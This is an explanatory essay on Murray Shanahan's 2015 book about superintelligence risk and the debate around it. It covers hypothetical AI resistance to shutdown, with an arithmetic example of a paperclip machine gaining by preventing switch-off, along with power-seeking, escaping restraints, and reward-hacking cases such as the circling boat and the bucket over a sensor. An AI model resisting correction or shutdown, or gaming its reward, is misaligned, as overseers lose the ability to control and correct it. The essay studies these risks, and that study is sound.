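# Murray Shanahan on existential risk and safe superintelligence in "The Technological Singularity" (2015)

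## What was Shanahan's book about, and what does its discussion of risk assume?

*The Technological Singularity* is a short book by Murray Shanahan, professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London, about the future of artificial intelligence. MIT Press published it in August 2015. Shanahan earned a doctorate in computing at Cambridge in 1987, was a scientific adviser on the film *Ex Machina* (2014), and has advised Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, which studies threats to human survival. In the book, he considers what might happen if machines matched and then surpassed human intelligence. He also discusses whether such machines could do humanity irreparable harm and what their makers could do about it.

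In discussing danger, Shanahan supposes that somebody has built a machine with human-level intelligence. He argues that far more capable machines would probably follow, perhaps very quickly. He describes such a machine as something that chooses its actions to get the highest possible score. A reader can doubt any one of these points and still accept the others.

### The book and the debate around it

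Shanahan uses "technological singularity" to mean the point at which artificial intelligence, or enhanced human intelligence, overtakes ordinary humans. According to *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of research on AI and human survival, the mathematician John von Neumann had already used the word "singularity" in the 1950s for a point at which technological progress becomes too rapid to comprehend. The word caught on only after a 1993 essay by Vernor Vinge, who thought that human extinction was one possible result. The inventor Ray Kurzweil, who later popularized the idea, was much more optimistic.

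In an interview with Imperial College London, Shanahan said that he wanted the book to be accessible to anyone with a basic understanding of computers, and that even within the AI community only a few people knew the main arguments. According to Penguin Random House's website, he aims to investigate a range of scenarios without making predictions. So a scenario can merit a chapter because it would be very bad, even if he thinks it unlikely. Perkowitz (2016), in *Removing Humans from the AI Loop*, reports that Shanahan saw only a slim chance of AI turning monstrous but considered the stakes too high to ignore.

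Shanahan had started work on the book "a couple of years" before publication, when few people were interested in the subject. In *Review by Murray Shanahan* (2013), an endorsement of a collection of essays on the singularity, he remarked that serious thinking about machines more intelligent than humans had begun only recently. By the time his own book appeared, the subject was in the newspapers. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who was more worried than Shanahan, had published a much longer book, *Superintelligence*, in 2014. The physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence "could spell the end of the human race", and Elon Musk, the founder of SpaceX, guessed that AI was probably the biggest existential threat of all. Others dismissed these fears. Eric Horvitz, who ran Microsoft's research laboratory in Redmond, said that losing control of the technology "isn't going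 to happen".

Shanahan was in the middle of it. Shanahan, in *Outreach*, a list of his talks and interviews, records a public discussion with Bostrom in July 2014, three BBC interviews on 2 December 2014, at least one of them a response to Hawking, and a lecture at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in February 2015. In January 2015 he was a panelist in Puerto Rico at "The Future of AI: Challenges and Opportunities", a conference that brought AI researchers together with people worried about the technology's long-term risks. That same month nearly 200 public intellectuals, Shanahan among them, answered the website Edge's annual question, which was about machines that think. As MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI* (2015) recounts, the prompt itself cited Bostrom on superintelligence and Hawking's warning. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a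 nonprofit that works on the safety of advanced AI.)

### Human-level AI, superintelligence and the reward function

The argument depends first on the term "human-level AI", which Shanahan's Edge essay, *Consciousness In Human-Level Artificial Intelligence* (2015), defines as a machine that can match a typical human in "every (or almost every) sphere of intellectual endeavour", and perhaps beat every human in a few. This definition covers only intellect, and a machine could meet it without being a genius. Shanahan argues that such a machine would have to be aware of the world, because it would need language and people use language mainly to talk about the world. He sees no obvious reason why it would have to be capable of joy or suffering.

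A superintelligence is a machine that far exceeds humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. A chess program that no human can beat doesn't qualify, because it can only play chess. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of an event that permanently destroys humanity's potential. A war that killed a billion people would be a catastrophe, but not an existential one if the survivors could rebuild.

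The reward function takes a little longer to explain. It is a rule that gives every outcome a score. The machine estimates how likely each outcome is if it takes a given action, and then works out the action's expected reward:

expected reward of an action = the sum, over all possible outcomes, of (probability of the outcome, given the action) × (score of the outcome)

It then takes the action with the highest total. Suppose a machine plans deliveries and scores 10 for a parcel that arrives today and 4 for one that arrives tomorrow. A parcel sent by the motorway has an 80% chance of arriving today, so the expected reward is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 4 = 8.8. The chance is 50% by the coast road, which gives an expected reward of 7, so the machine chooses the motorway. Fuel, noise and the driver's stress affect the choice only if somebody has included them in the scores.

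### Two routes to human-level AI

One way to build human-level AI is to copy a brain, which is called whole brain emulation. Shanahan's premise, as Perkowitz quotes it, is that "human behavior is determined by physical processes in the brain". A human brain has about 80 billion neurons, each of which receives impulses from other neurons and sends out its own. If engineers had electronic elements that turned the same inputs into the same outputs, and connected enough of them in the right pattern, the result should behave like the original brain.

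Perkowitz objects that nobody understands how firing neurons produce a person's inner experience, but he then sets the worry aside. That seems right for a discussion of risk, because the risk depends on what the machine does. An emulation that behaved intelligently but felt nothing could do as much damage as one with a rich inner life.

In *Future Politics*, Jamie Susskind quotes Shanahan's argument that human-level AI is possible because human brains already show that an assembly of billions of tiny, low-power components can have human-level intelligence. This is a good argument that matter can be arranged to produce such intelligence, but it doesn't establish whether engineers will ever find out how to do it.

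Shanahan's plan begins with simulating a mouse brain, which has about 70 million neurons, roughly a thousandth of the human number. He held that existing computers could already simulate that many neurons but lacked the necessary scan of every neuron and connection. John Wyatt's Tech Human review, *The Technological Singularity*, adds that the simulation might run on "neuromorphic" hardware, custom circuits that closely resemble brain tissue, and that its builders could connect it to a robot or to a virtual body in a virtual world. They would then add billions more neurons and new parts, such as a module for language. Shanahan thought that a working simulation of a mouse brain would "kick-start progress toward human-level AI", but, as Perkowitz notes, he conceded that the later steps depend on breakthroughs he could not specify.

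The upgrades are the weakest part of the plan. Copying a brain is attractive because engineers do not have to understand how it works. But a mouse has no language module to copy, so engineers would have to know how language works in a brain to add one. They could avoid this problem by scanning a human brain directly, but the map would be about a thousand times larger.

Mapping even a mouse brain has been slow. According to Wyatt, Shanahan expected roughly mouse-level AI to become feasible in the near term. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes a reconstruction of a whole adult fruit fly brain, but for the mouse only a wiring diagram of part of the visual cortex. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer* is sympathetic to brain emulation but still calls achieving it at human scale within our lifetime "a monumental task".

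The other route, which does not copy a brain, has two components, according to Techietonics' *Book Review The Technological Singularity by Murray Shanahan*. A learning system builds a probabilistic model of the world from data and uses it to predict what will happen. An optimizer then uses those predictions to search for the actions that score best on the reward function. The machine acts, observes the result, corrects its model and searches again. In the delivery example, the learned model produces the 80% and 50% figures, and the optimizer chooses the motorway.

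A design like this keeps the machine's knowledge separate from its goal. Its builders could replace the reward function and keep the model, and the machine would have exactly the same knowledge of roads and parcels but work toward something else. Nobody can change a person's goals this way. Better learning improves the machine's predictions, but it doesn't bring the reward function closer to what people would like it to be.

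*Uploads and Emulations*, a blog companion to a book on virtual humans, uses Shanahan's label "Engineering AI" for this second route and judges it the more realistic of the two for the near future. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, summarizing Bostrom's chapter, notes that a very close copy of a brain is an emulation, while a machine that borrows only a few key insights from brains "might be very unlike humans". "Brain-inspired" therefore covers a wide range of designs, and a heavily upgraded mouse would fall between these two extremes.

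### From human-level AI to superintelligence

Shanahan thought that human-level AI would "almost inevitably" lead to superintelligence, possibly quickly. Bostrom agreed in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen* (The Conversation, September 2014), where he expected superintelligence "shortly" after human-level machines, though he claimed no strong opinion about when those machines would arrive. Shanahan gives quite different kinds of reasons, and it helps to ask what each would require.

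The first human-level AI might take decades of research, but copying it takes only another computer to run it on. Electronic signals also take nanoseconds, while the brain's electrochemical signals take milliseconds, so a digital brain "can be speeded up", as Techietonics quotes from the book. The likely gain is smaller than the millionfold difference between those units, since a computer performs many operations to simulate a single impulse. At ten times human speed, a machine would finish a year's work in about five weeks. Even at human speed, a machine that needs no meals or sleep could in principle do three times as much work as an equally able person who works eight hours a day.

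Adjusting the brain itself is harder. In a passage that Wyatt quotes, Shanahan imagines simulating the effects of caffeine and other drugs without side effects on a body, then altering the brain's many other parameters to suit a task. Some of this might be done by trial and error, which is practical when there are many copies to experiment on. But enlarging the regions that handle planning and reasoning would require understanding what they do.

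If a human-level AI can do what its designers did, it can design a better AI, which can design a better one still, and "the ordinary human is removed from the loop". But each round of self-improvement requires someone or something to discover a better design, and more computers only provide more and faster workers to look for it.

With more hardware alone, a thousand copies of one competent engineer, running at ten times human speed and working normal human hours, would do ten thousand engineer-years of work every year. That would far exceed what any human team could do on many tasks, but it might achieve nothing on a task that needs an insight the original engineer could never have had. Bostrom allows for this in *Superintelligence* when he suggests that emulations might pull ahead of humanity "only in speed and size of population", without thinking thoughts of a higher quality. Hardware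 can also run short, because if the first human-level AI takes up the largest data center in the world, no other data center will be large enough to run a second.

"Almost inevitably" is fair for the gains in speed and numbers, once computers are cheap enough, but too strong for the self-improvement loop. The loop depends on how hard the next idea is to find, and the ease of copying programs is not evidence about that. A better kind of mind raises a separate problem, which Shanahan had discussed in an earlier paper, *Satori Before Singularity*. He asked how much sense humans can make of a being whose cognitive architecture is qualitatively superior to their own. His one suggestion was that human thought has a built-in commitment to dividing the world into subject and object, and that an AI without our biological heritage might overcome it.

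### Why the route matters

What a machine wants is the set of outcomes it will steer toward. People have very different evidence about those outcomes depending on which of the two routes is taken.

A faithful emulation of a human brain would start with human drives, such as curiosity, fear, attachment and vanity. People with these drives have harmed each other, so the emulation might also behave badly. But humans have long practice in predicting each other, and most of what they have learned would apply to the emulation, at least at first.

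A human-like brain would be less predictable after a few alterations. In another passage that Tech Human reproduces, Shanahan points out that most people would object to having their meals and sleep replaced by work, but that "the reward function of a designer brain could be tuned differently". He adds that many corporations would regard a "willing intellectual slave" as the perfect employee. The owner of a human-like brain therefore has a commercial motive to change the human drives that made it predictable. The upgraded mouse would be hard to predict from the start, because nobody has any experience of a creature with a rodent's drives and a command of language.

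An AI engineered from scratch has no inherited drives that people could reason from. Shanahan observes in his Edge essay that purpose, awareness, self-knowledge and the capacity to suffer occur together in healthy humans, but an AI could have some without the others. A stranger's intelligence is some evidence that they feel pain and can recognize it in others, but people couldn't infer this from the intelligence of such a machine. When Imperial asked whether human-level AI would be human-like or "an alien sort of intelligence", Shanahan answered that nobody knows, though people can make educated guesses.

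Any guess about how an engineered superintelligence would behave has to begin with its reward function. From the complete function, its makers could learn what result the machine was working toward, but much less about what it would do to get there. Similarly, someone who knows that a chess program plays to win can predict that it will beat an amateur, but not what its next move will be.

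## Why did he think a superintelligent machine could be dangerous?

The danger in Shanahan's book comes from the reward function. As Tech Human reports, he recognized that a superintelligent AI might wreak havoc in order to maximize its reward. The argument has four premises:

1. The machine chooses whichever actions have the highest expected reward.
2. The reward function captures only part of what its makers want.
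3. A very capable machine finds ways to score highly that its makers did not foresee.
4. Some of those ways are catastrophic.

The reward function of the machine that plans deliveries leaves out other drivers, so they do not affect its choices. This does little harm while the machine can only choose between two roads. A more capable machine might work out that parcels arrive sooner when other people stay off the motorway, and a far more capable one might find a way to keep them off. The reward function would be the same in every case, but the machine would have more options.

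In *Minds Like Ours*, the abstract of a February lecture in Cambridge, Shanahan (2015) argued that an AI engineered from first principles would reach its goals in ways that are hard to predict "and therefore hard to control", especially if it could improve its own design. But unpredictability alone does not make something hard to control, since a farmer who cannot predict where a bull will walk can still fence it in. Shanahan's argument must also assume that the machine could overcome any restraint its makers built, which is plausible for a superintelligence and much less so for a machine at human level.

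In Shanahan's view, a superintelligent machine could be dangerous without hating anyone or feeling anything at all. MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome* quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who says the concern is "simply the ability to make high-quality decisions", where quality means how well an action serves the objective people have specified.

### The paperclip maximizer

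Bostrom's best-known example is a powerful AI given the task of making paperclips. According to Chen (2014), in *Is Artificial Intelligence a Threat?*, Bostrom devised it to expose flaws in how people imagine superintelligence, which they tend to picture as an especially clever math nerd. The AI is clever enough to fool humans and amass resources, and it eventually turns as much matter as it can into paperclips, including the matter people need to live. Shanahan replied to the example in 2012, and his book describes the same kind of danger, in which havoc is a by-product of maximizing the reward.

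A superintelligence would probably realize that nobody wanted this, as most people first respond, but it might not change its goal. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group summary of Bostrom's chapter on such failures, gives the example of a machine whose goal is to make people smile. It points out that the machine could know what its programmers meant and still have only the goal they gave it. Bostrom's general claim, the orthogonality thesis, is that any level of intelligence can go together with almost any final goal.

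The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon dispute this. They accept the thesis if intelligence only means skill at finding means to an end, but argue that a machine would need a richer kind of intelligence to threaten humanity, one that includes reflecting on its own goals. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of arguments for catastrophic risk, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini reply that many people in history have threatened large parts of humanity without reflecting on their goals in this way. That seems a good answer, because those people were certainly capable of reflection and it did not stop them.

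### Bad goals and bad means

A machine can do harm because its reward function describes the wrong result, a problem called reward misspecification. Bales and colleagues describe a system whose designers wanted it to win a boat-racing video game but rewarded it for collecting points. It steered the boat in circles, collecting points indefinitely, and never won. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, recounts another case, in which designers rewarded an agent for keeping down the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see, and it put a bucket over its head.

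A machine can also reach the right result by terrible means. The AI pioneer Marvin Minsky speculated about a machine that consumes the Earth to build supercomputers for proving the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics. The goal itself is fine, since a valid proof is what the mathematicians wanted. *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) gives a similar case in which a machine looking for a cure for cancer kidnaps people to experiment on.

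Both kinds of failure can fairly be called misspecification, since a complete reward function would have penalized kidnapping, but they need different fixes. The boat's designers could see from the result that something was wrong and fix it by rewarding victory. A better definition of "cure" would not protect the patients from being kidnapped. To do that, the designers would have to think of everything the machine might damage while pursuing its goal.

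Giving the machine a more modest goal is not enough either. Bostrom considers a machine that only has to make ten paperclips. Once it seems to have made them, it can still raise its expected reward slightly by becoming more certain that there are ten, and it could devote enormous resources to checking. He calls this "infrastructure profusion" and distinguishes it from "perverse instantiation", in which a machine satisfies the wording of its goal in a way that its programmers never intended, such as making people smile by paralyzing their faces.

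### Instrumental goals

An instrumental goal is one that a machine pursues because it helps achieve another goal. In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that nearly all highly capable AI systems would have reasons to keep themselves running, preserve their current goals and acquire resources. He called these and a few others the "basic AI drives". In 2012 Bostrom refined the idea into the instrumental convergence thesis, which says that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain instrumental goals because those goals help with a wide range of final goals. *Instrumental Convergence*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares this to driving, where people have many different destinations but almost all of them have to stop for fuel.

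A small calculation shows where the incentive comes from. As an illustration, suppose a machine makes 1 million paperclips a year, its reward is the number of clips it makes over ten years, and there is a 50% chance that its owners will switch it off after the first year. Its expected total is:

0.5 × 1 million + 0.5 × 10 million = 5.5 million clips

If the machine could make sure of staying on, its expected output would rise by 4.5 million clips, to 10 million. It therefore has a reason to prevent the switch-off, although nobody put survival in the reward function. Even if it lost four years of production by doing so, it would still make 6 million clips, more than the 5.5 million expected otherwise.

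Whether the machine would resist being switched off depends on its reward and its circumstances. If the reward counted every clip from the factory, and the owners planned to install an equally productive replacement, switching the first machine off would not reduce the count, so it would have no reason to resist. To resist, the machine would also have to know about the switch and be able to do something about it.

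Some items on Omohundro's list are less certain than others. Bales and colleagues report an argument by the legal scholar Peter Salib that an AI might avoid improving itself because it might be unable to control the goals of its improved successor. This matters for Shanahan because his route to superintelligence includes machines that design better machines. A human-level AI that could not give its successor the right goals would face much the same danger from that successor as people face from the AI.

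### Does an advanced AI have to maximize a reward?

Shanahan's picture suits a machine whose optimizer uses an explicit reward function to choose every action. In reinforcement learning, designers can instead use reward to train a system. The system attempts a task and receives a score, and a training process then changes it so that it will do better next time. The finished system may not contain the scoring rule or aim for a high score. Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, therefore distinguishes between what a system is rewarded for in training and what it learns to pursue.

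This undermines the first premise as it stands, but it is not much comfort. Bales and colleagues describe a system that researchers trained to collect virtual apples and avoid monsters. It learned to collect shields, which were useful against monsters, and kept collecting them in places where there were no monsters. The researchers had rewarded the right things, but the system still learned an unwanted habit. This problem, called goal misgeneralization, means that even a perfect reward function would not guarantee the intended goal.

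The engineer Eric Drexler argued in 2019 that it is both possible and desirable to build advanced AI systems without goals of their own. Joe Carlsmith, a researcher on AI risk, answers that systems which pursue goals are very useful for complicated work, so people will build them deliberately or training will produce them by accident. Carlsmith's prediction is more plausible, because developers have already built goal-pursuing assistants such as Auto-GPT on top of a chatbot. Drexler's systems would be safer only as long as nobody did the same to them.

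So the first premise can be weaker than the one in the list, because the argument only needs a machine that pursues some goals competently and persistently. But such a machine could have many goals at once, and Shanahan suggested in his Edge essay that a human-level AI would have "a complex set of goals". Its behavior would be much harder to predict than a paperclip maximizer's.

### From useful to catastrophic

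David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, bases his criticism on this point. He splits instrumental convergence into claims of increasing strength. The weakest is that things like power would help with a wide range of goals. A stronger claim is that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue them. The argument for existential risk needs a still stronger claim, that these agents would pursue them to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity if they succeeded.

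Shanahan grants that money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Similarly, a machine could find power useful and still not seek it if doing so would cause a catastrophe. In the paperclip illustration, the machine resists being switched off because its reward depends only on clips. If harming its owners reduced its reward by more than the value of 4.5 million clips, it would let them switch it off.

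Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021) tried to close the gap mathematically. They modeled an agent that moves between states, each with its own reward. Shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave, while staying on gives it access to many. For any set of rewards, under most ways of assigning them to the states, the agent does at least as well by avoiding shutdown. In this sense, most reward functions favor staying on.

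Thorstad objects that counting shuffles of a reward function is a poor guide to a real machine's goals. If the modelers replaced the one shutdown state with a large network of harmless states in which the agent counts sheep forever, the same count would show most reward functions favoring those states. He also uses himself as an example. Faced with an old lady at a crossing, he could help her, rob her, blackmail her or murder her, and most ways of shuffling his values over these options would favor a crime. That does not make him likely to commit one, because his upbringing did not assign his values at random, and designers do not choose reward functions at random either.

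These objections are convincing against the theorem, but the best reply to Thorstad doesn't depend on it. His bank example works because he already has scruples, and the dispute is about whether an engineered machine would have them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares model an agent that can take resources from different regions of the universe. It trades and cooperates with others only as long as this gains it more than taking what they have, and it leaves the humans' region alone only if it places some value on its state. Even then the region may not be safe, because the agent may have more to gain elsewhere.

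A concern for people that restrains a weak machine may be far too small to restrain a powerful one. Suppose the paperclip machine's makers build in such a concern by deducting 5 million from its reward if it resists them. Resisting then yields 5 million and accepting the risk of being switched off yields 5.5 million, so the machine does not resist. If it could make a thousand times as many clips and the deduction stayed the same, resisting would yield almost 10 billion and accepting the risk would yield 5.5 billion, so it would resist.

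Thorstad calls this "rapid swamping" and asks why anyone should expect developers to build such a machine. The example assumes a reward that rises without limit as output rises, and few human values are like that. Thorstad is right that usefulness alone does not make a catastrophe likely. But Shanahan's argument doesn't require a catastrophe to be likely, because he thought the chance of disaster was slim and asked only that people take it seriously. The reply to Thorstad is enough to support a slim chance of disaster, but it gives no way to estimate the odds.

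### Understanding what people want

Thorstad also doubts that a superintelligence would be so bad at understanding instructions. He told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to suppose it was a superintelligent computer with the sole aim of curing cancer quickly, and asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up the research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence that a language model can tell what people would object to, but weaker evidence about what a model will do when working on a task.

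Working systems have sometimes done what a task literally specified without doing what their designers intended, as the boat and the bucket show. In another case, from Thorstad, designers wanted a red Lego brick stacked on a blue one and rewarded the system for the height of the red brick's top. The system learned to stand the red brick upright and let go. These cases support mild forms of Shanahan's second and third premises, since each system found a way to score that its designers did not want. The systems were simple, though, and Thorstad argues that language models, which understand a good deal about morality, are much less prone to exploit mistakes of this kind.

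In his earlier paper, Thorstad complains that many arguments for disaster treat machines as wise enough to overpower humanity but too foolish to grasp the reasons against doing so. This complaint doesn't apply to the machine whose only goal is to make people smile, because it grasps those reasons but isn't moved by them. Thorstad replies that someone has to argue for this lack of motivation rather than assume it. That is fair, and the examples of the boat and the Lego brick don't support the assumption, because neither system understood what its designers wanted.

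Steering a boat in circles is also very different from seizing resources or resisting shutdown, so these cases are very little evidence for the fourth premise. But even rare failures would be hard to accept in a superintelligence. If it failed at only one task in every thousand, it would still fail about ten times in ten thousand tasks, and a single failure might be enough to cause irreparable harm.

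## Did he think superintelligence could be made safe?

Shanahan hoped that people could make superintelligence safe, but he saw serious difficulties with every approach. Its makers could limit what the machine can do, or write moral constraints into its reward function. They could also make it human-like as well as human-level. He favored this last approach in a talk in Cambridge in February 2015, though he had moral doubts about it.

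### Limiting what the machine can do

The most direct safeguard is to restrict the machine's power to act. For instance, the owners of the delivery machine could let it recommend routes and leave every decision to a human dispatcher. Such a restriction limits the damage the machine can do even if its reward function is badly written.

Shanahan doubted that limits would be enough to make a superintelligence safe. The people who set them would have to anticipate a machine far more capable than themselves. Even if a limit had held for years on a human-level machine, that would be poor evidence that it would hold on a much more capable successor.

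Limiting an AI also means losing some of its benefits. According to Tech Human, Shanahan thought faster science was the best hope of solving problems such as climate change, poverty and dementia, and that human-level AI could speed science up by supplying more brilliant minds. A machine that could only give advice might still contribute a lot, because human scientists could run the experiments it proposed. But they would run them at human speed, and a rival who let a machine run the whole laboratory would probably get results first.

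Shanahan expected this kind of rivalry. According to IBTimes UK's report on the Cambridge talk, he said that commercial forces would encourage people to build "ruthless maximisation processes", and that companies or governments might use AI to subvert markets or rig elections. Governments would build military systems "just in case the others do it", which would make the process very difficult to stop. He still thought it premature to ban any AI research, since there was no evidence that anyone would reach human-level AI, and he preferred to steer the research in a safer direction. That was a reasonable case against a ban in 2015, but it leaves nobody to enforce the limits, because a careful company can restrict only its own machine.

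### Moral constraints in the reward function

A machine with good enough values would need fewer limits. In a passage that Tech Human quotes, Shanahan considers a reward function in which "actions violating a moral constraint have an overwhelmingly negative value". The machine is free to act, but it never chooses a plan that includes a violation when it has one that doesn't. He says this sounds like a good idea but is "surprisingly difficult to implement".

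To illustrate why with invented numbers, suppose a harmless plan earns 100 points, a harmful plan earns 1,000, violating a moral constraint subtracts 1,000,000, and doing nothing earns 0.

| Plan | Reward for the task | Expected penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Harmful, and the constraints cover the harm | 1,000 | 1,000,000 | −999,000 |
| Harmful, but the constraints omit the harm | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 |
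| Useful, with a 0.1% chance of a violation | 100 | 1,000 | −900 |

The machine chooses the harmless plan, as its makers intended, if the constraints cover the harm. But if they forgot to include that harm, the harmful plan loses no extra points and scores 900 points higher than the harmless one. A longer list of constraints would not necessarily help, because the machine will still choose a harmful plan if a single omission allows one that scores higher than the rest.

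The makers could replace the list with a general rule against harming people, but then they would have to define harm. Luke Muehlhauser, who ran MIRI while Shanahan was writing the book, drew on moral philosophy, psychology and neuroeconomics to argue that human values are complex and hard to specify. He recommended looking at "ideal preferences", roughly what people would want if they were better informed and thought more clearly. These may be a better target, but somebody would still have to work out what they are.

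Isaac Asimov's fictional robots obey a law against injuring human beings, and his plots depend on how hard that law is to interpret. Shanahan discussed the law in Y Combinator's *Ex Machina's Scientific Advisor* (2017), an interview he gave after joining Google's AI company DeepMind. He said that building anything like it into a robot would be "immensely difficult". Ava, the robot in *Ex Machina*, might reason that she is human and that the law therefore justifies protecting herself. He added that nobody yet knew how to make an AI that could even understand such laws. Language models have since largely removed that obstacle, as GPT-4o's sensible answer about curing cancer suggests. But a machine that understands a rule still has to judge doubtful cases, and the penalty for breaking the rule affects its choice only if it predicts that a plan will break it.

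The useful plan in the table has the opposite problem. It is almost certainly harmless, but the 0.1% chance of a violation lowers its expected score by 1,000 points, so the machine would do nothing instead. With these numbers, it would accept a plan worth 100 points only if the chance of a violation were below 1 in 10,000. Most surgery is more likely than that to seriously harm the patient.

Doing nothing may not satisfy the constraints either. Asimov's law forbids a robot to let people come to harm through inaction, and there is always a small chance that someone will be harmed. MIRI's *AI Alignment* credits the computer scientist Peter Norvig with observing that the robot's other laws would therefore never matter. In their textbook, Norvig and Stuart Russell warn of a robot that stops a person from crossing the street because the chance of harm is not zero.

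A smaller penalty would make the machine less likely to reject useful plans over small risks, but it would also take less reward to outweigh a violation. If the penalty were 10,000 points, a 0.1% chance of a violation would lower a plan's expected score by only 10 points, so the machine would accept the useful plan. It would also accept a plan certain to violate a constraint if the plan earned 20,000. The makers could rule this out by capping the reward for any task at 1,000 points, but the machine would still prefer a plan worth 1,000 to the harmless one worth 100 whenever the chance of a violation was below 9%.

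They could instead forbid only plans with more than a 0.1% chance of a violation. But if the machine carried out a thousand plans that each had exactly a 0.1% chance, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one violation would be about 63%.

Sometimes every available plan violates a constraint. In the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill three people unless somebody diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Shanahan told Y Combinator that dilemmas like this make it obvious that no simple, single rule is enough. If each option lost the same million points, the penalties would cancel out and the machine would decide by the ordinary reward alone. If the penalty rose with the number of deaths, the machine would always kill one person to save three, which many people think is sometimes wrong.

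Constraints are therefore most useful against harms that people can name in advance and a machine can recognize with confidence, and they protect much less against the unforeseen plans a superintelligence would probably find.

### Making AI human-like

In "Minds Like Ours", a talk he gave in Cambridge on 20 February 2015, Shanahan proposed making AI human-like as well as human-level as a way of achieving value alignment, which means making a machine's aims agree with what people want or ought to want. A kind person, for example, does not need a list of forbidden acts to avoid hurting people.

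Writers on AI risk often warn against anthropomorphism, ascribing human characteristics to something that is not human. Shanahan mentions this warning at the start of his abstract, but points out that designers could deliberately build a machine that really had those characteristics. In July 2015 he told The Escapist that people could build human-level AI with or without human-like emotions. "It all depends how we build it," he said that November on a podcast from the venture capital firm a16z.

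According to IBTimes UK, he said in the talk that people would have two options if nothing could stop the drive toward human-level AI. They could build a potentially dangerous machine based on ruthless optimization without moral reasoning, or base one on human psychology and perhaps neurology. "Right now my vote is for option two," he said, in the hope of "harmonious co-existence". To understand the world as people do, the machine would need to be able to recognize others, form relationships, communicate and empathize.

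Empathy could prevent harms that a list of constraints doesn't cover, because someone who is upset by other people's distress has a reason not to cause it. A human-like machine should also be easier to predict than one engineered from scratch, which would give people a better chance of noticing that something was wrong.

Shanahan also wanted the machine to have some form of homeostasis, the process by which a body keeps conditions such as its temperature within a healthy range. He compared a powerful optimizer that gets out of control to "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", in which an enchanted broom fetches water until the house floods. A hungry animal eats until it is full and then does something else, and a machine with needs it could satisfy would likewise have less reason to keep acquiring resources. But homeostasis doesn't guarantee restraint, since human bodies have it too and some people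 never think they have enough money.

People also lie, steal and start wars. In Edge's *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?* (2015), Alun Anderson, a former editor of *New Scientist*, observed that humans' need to manipulate and deceive others grew as they evolved to live in larger groups. The abilities that Shanahan wanted to give the machine, such as recognizing others and forming relationships, are just as useful for deceiving people. Empathy restrains most people most of the time, but they tend to feel it more for those close to them. People can also be stopped by others of roughly equal strength, but a superintelligence would have no such equals around it.

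Human-likeness may even work against the first remedy, limiting what the machine can do. Shanahan told a16z that a person in the position of Ava, whose maker keeps her locked up, would want to get out. A human-like machine might hate being confined, whereas one engineered from scratch might object only if confinement got in the way of a goal.

A kind machine might not stay kind, either, because the company that tuned a designer brain to want nothing but work could reduce its empathy in the same way. An army would have an obvious reason to do so. Someone would need to make the change only once and could then copy the altered brain. This objection is awkward for Shanahan because the commercial and military pressures he described in the same talk would push developers to make these changes. The same pressures would favor the faster route, and if a machine engineered from scratch came first,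 a human-like one might arrive too late to help. Shanahan thought people ought to build the human-like kind, but he gave little reason to expect that they would.

### Empathy and suffering

Shanahan ended the abstract of his talk with a different worry, asking whether we really want to create something that is "not only capable of empathy, but also capable of suffering". The number of suffering minds could be very large, because copying a miserable mind a thousand times would probably create a thousand miserable minds.

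Suffering would also make the machine harder to keep safe. In another passage that Tech Human quotes, Shanahan asks how a brain-inspired AI with feelings would regard the prospect of being copied and having some of its copies destroyed. Engineers routinely copy a program, alter it and delete the versions that do not work. If the program could suffer, each of these steps might wrong it, so its makers would have moral reasons not to use some of their best ways to correct mistakes.

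The worry would disappear if computers could not be conscious. Some supporters of integrated information theory, which ties consciousness to the way a system integrates information, think that human-level AI on conventional computers could not be conscious. Shanahan (2015), in *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence*, criticized this position with variations on a thought experiment in which somebody gradually replaces a brain's neurons with artificial ones. If every replacement does exactly what the old neuron did, the person behaves the same throughout, and it is hard to say when consciousness would have disappeared. Shanahan was unwilling to dismiss the possibility of machine suffering just because the machine was a computer, but he did not reject the theory outright or champion functionalism, the view that mental states depend on what a system does and not on what it is made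 of.

If concern for others has to come from feelings like ours, engineers cannot easily get the safety benefit of empathy without the risk of suffering. In *The Space of Possible Minds*, Shanahan imagines an AI that is aware of its surroundings but has no emotions and cannot suffer. Such an AI might be able to tell that a person was in pain without caring, as a torturer can. To make it care, its makers could add a penalty for other people's pain to its reward function. They would then face the same problems they had with moral constraints, because they would have to decide what counts as pain and how heavily to weigh it against everything else.

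An AI that is not human-like might suffer too. In his Edge essay, Shanahan imagined somebody frustrating an AI's every attempt to reach its goals, and asked whether it would be suffering even if it could not feel pain as humans do. He suspected that people would not know how to answer until they faced such an AI, when it might be too late to decide against creating it. So the possibility of suffering counts against both routes, though more heavily against a close copy of a brain, since brains are the only things we know can suffer.

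On the a16z podcast, he said that people could fail to treat a conscious machine as conscious, which could be terrible for the machine. They could also treat a machine as conscious when it was not, which could be dangerous for people because they might hesitate to switch off a harmful machine for fear that it would suffer.

### Language models

Today's language models do not fit neatly into either of the book's two routes. Their developers train them on an enormous amount of human writing rather than copying a brain, then use reinforcement learning to encourage the behavior they want. The models therefore learn a great deal about human values without a human body or upbringing.

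Shanahan had anticipated part of this. He told a16z that his book used the phrase "vicarious embodiment" for an AI that learns from the experience of those who have bodies, for example by watching videos of people picking things up. He was thinking mainly of how a machine might learn about the physical world. A model also learns from human writing how people comfort, persuade and threaten each other.

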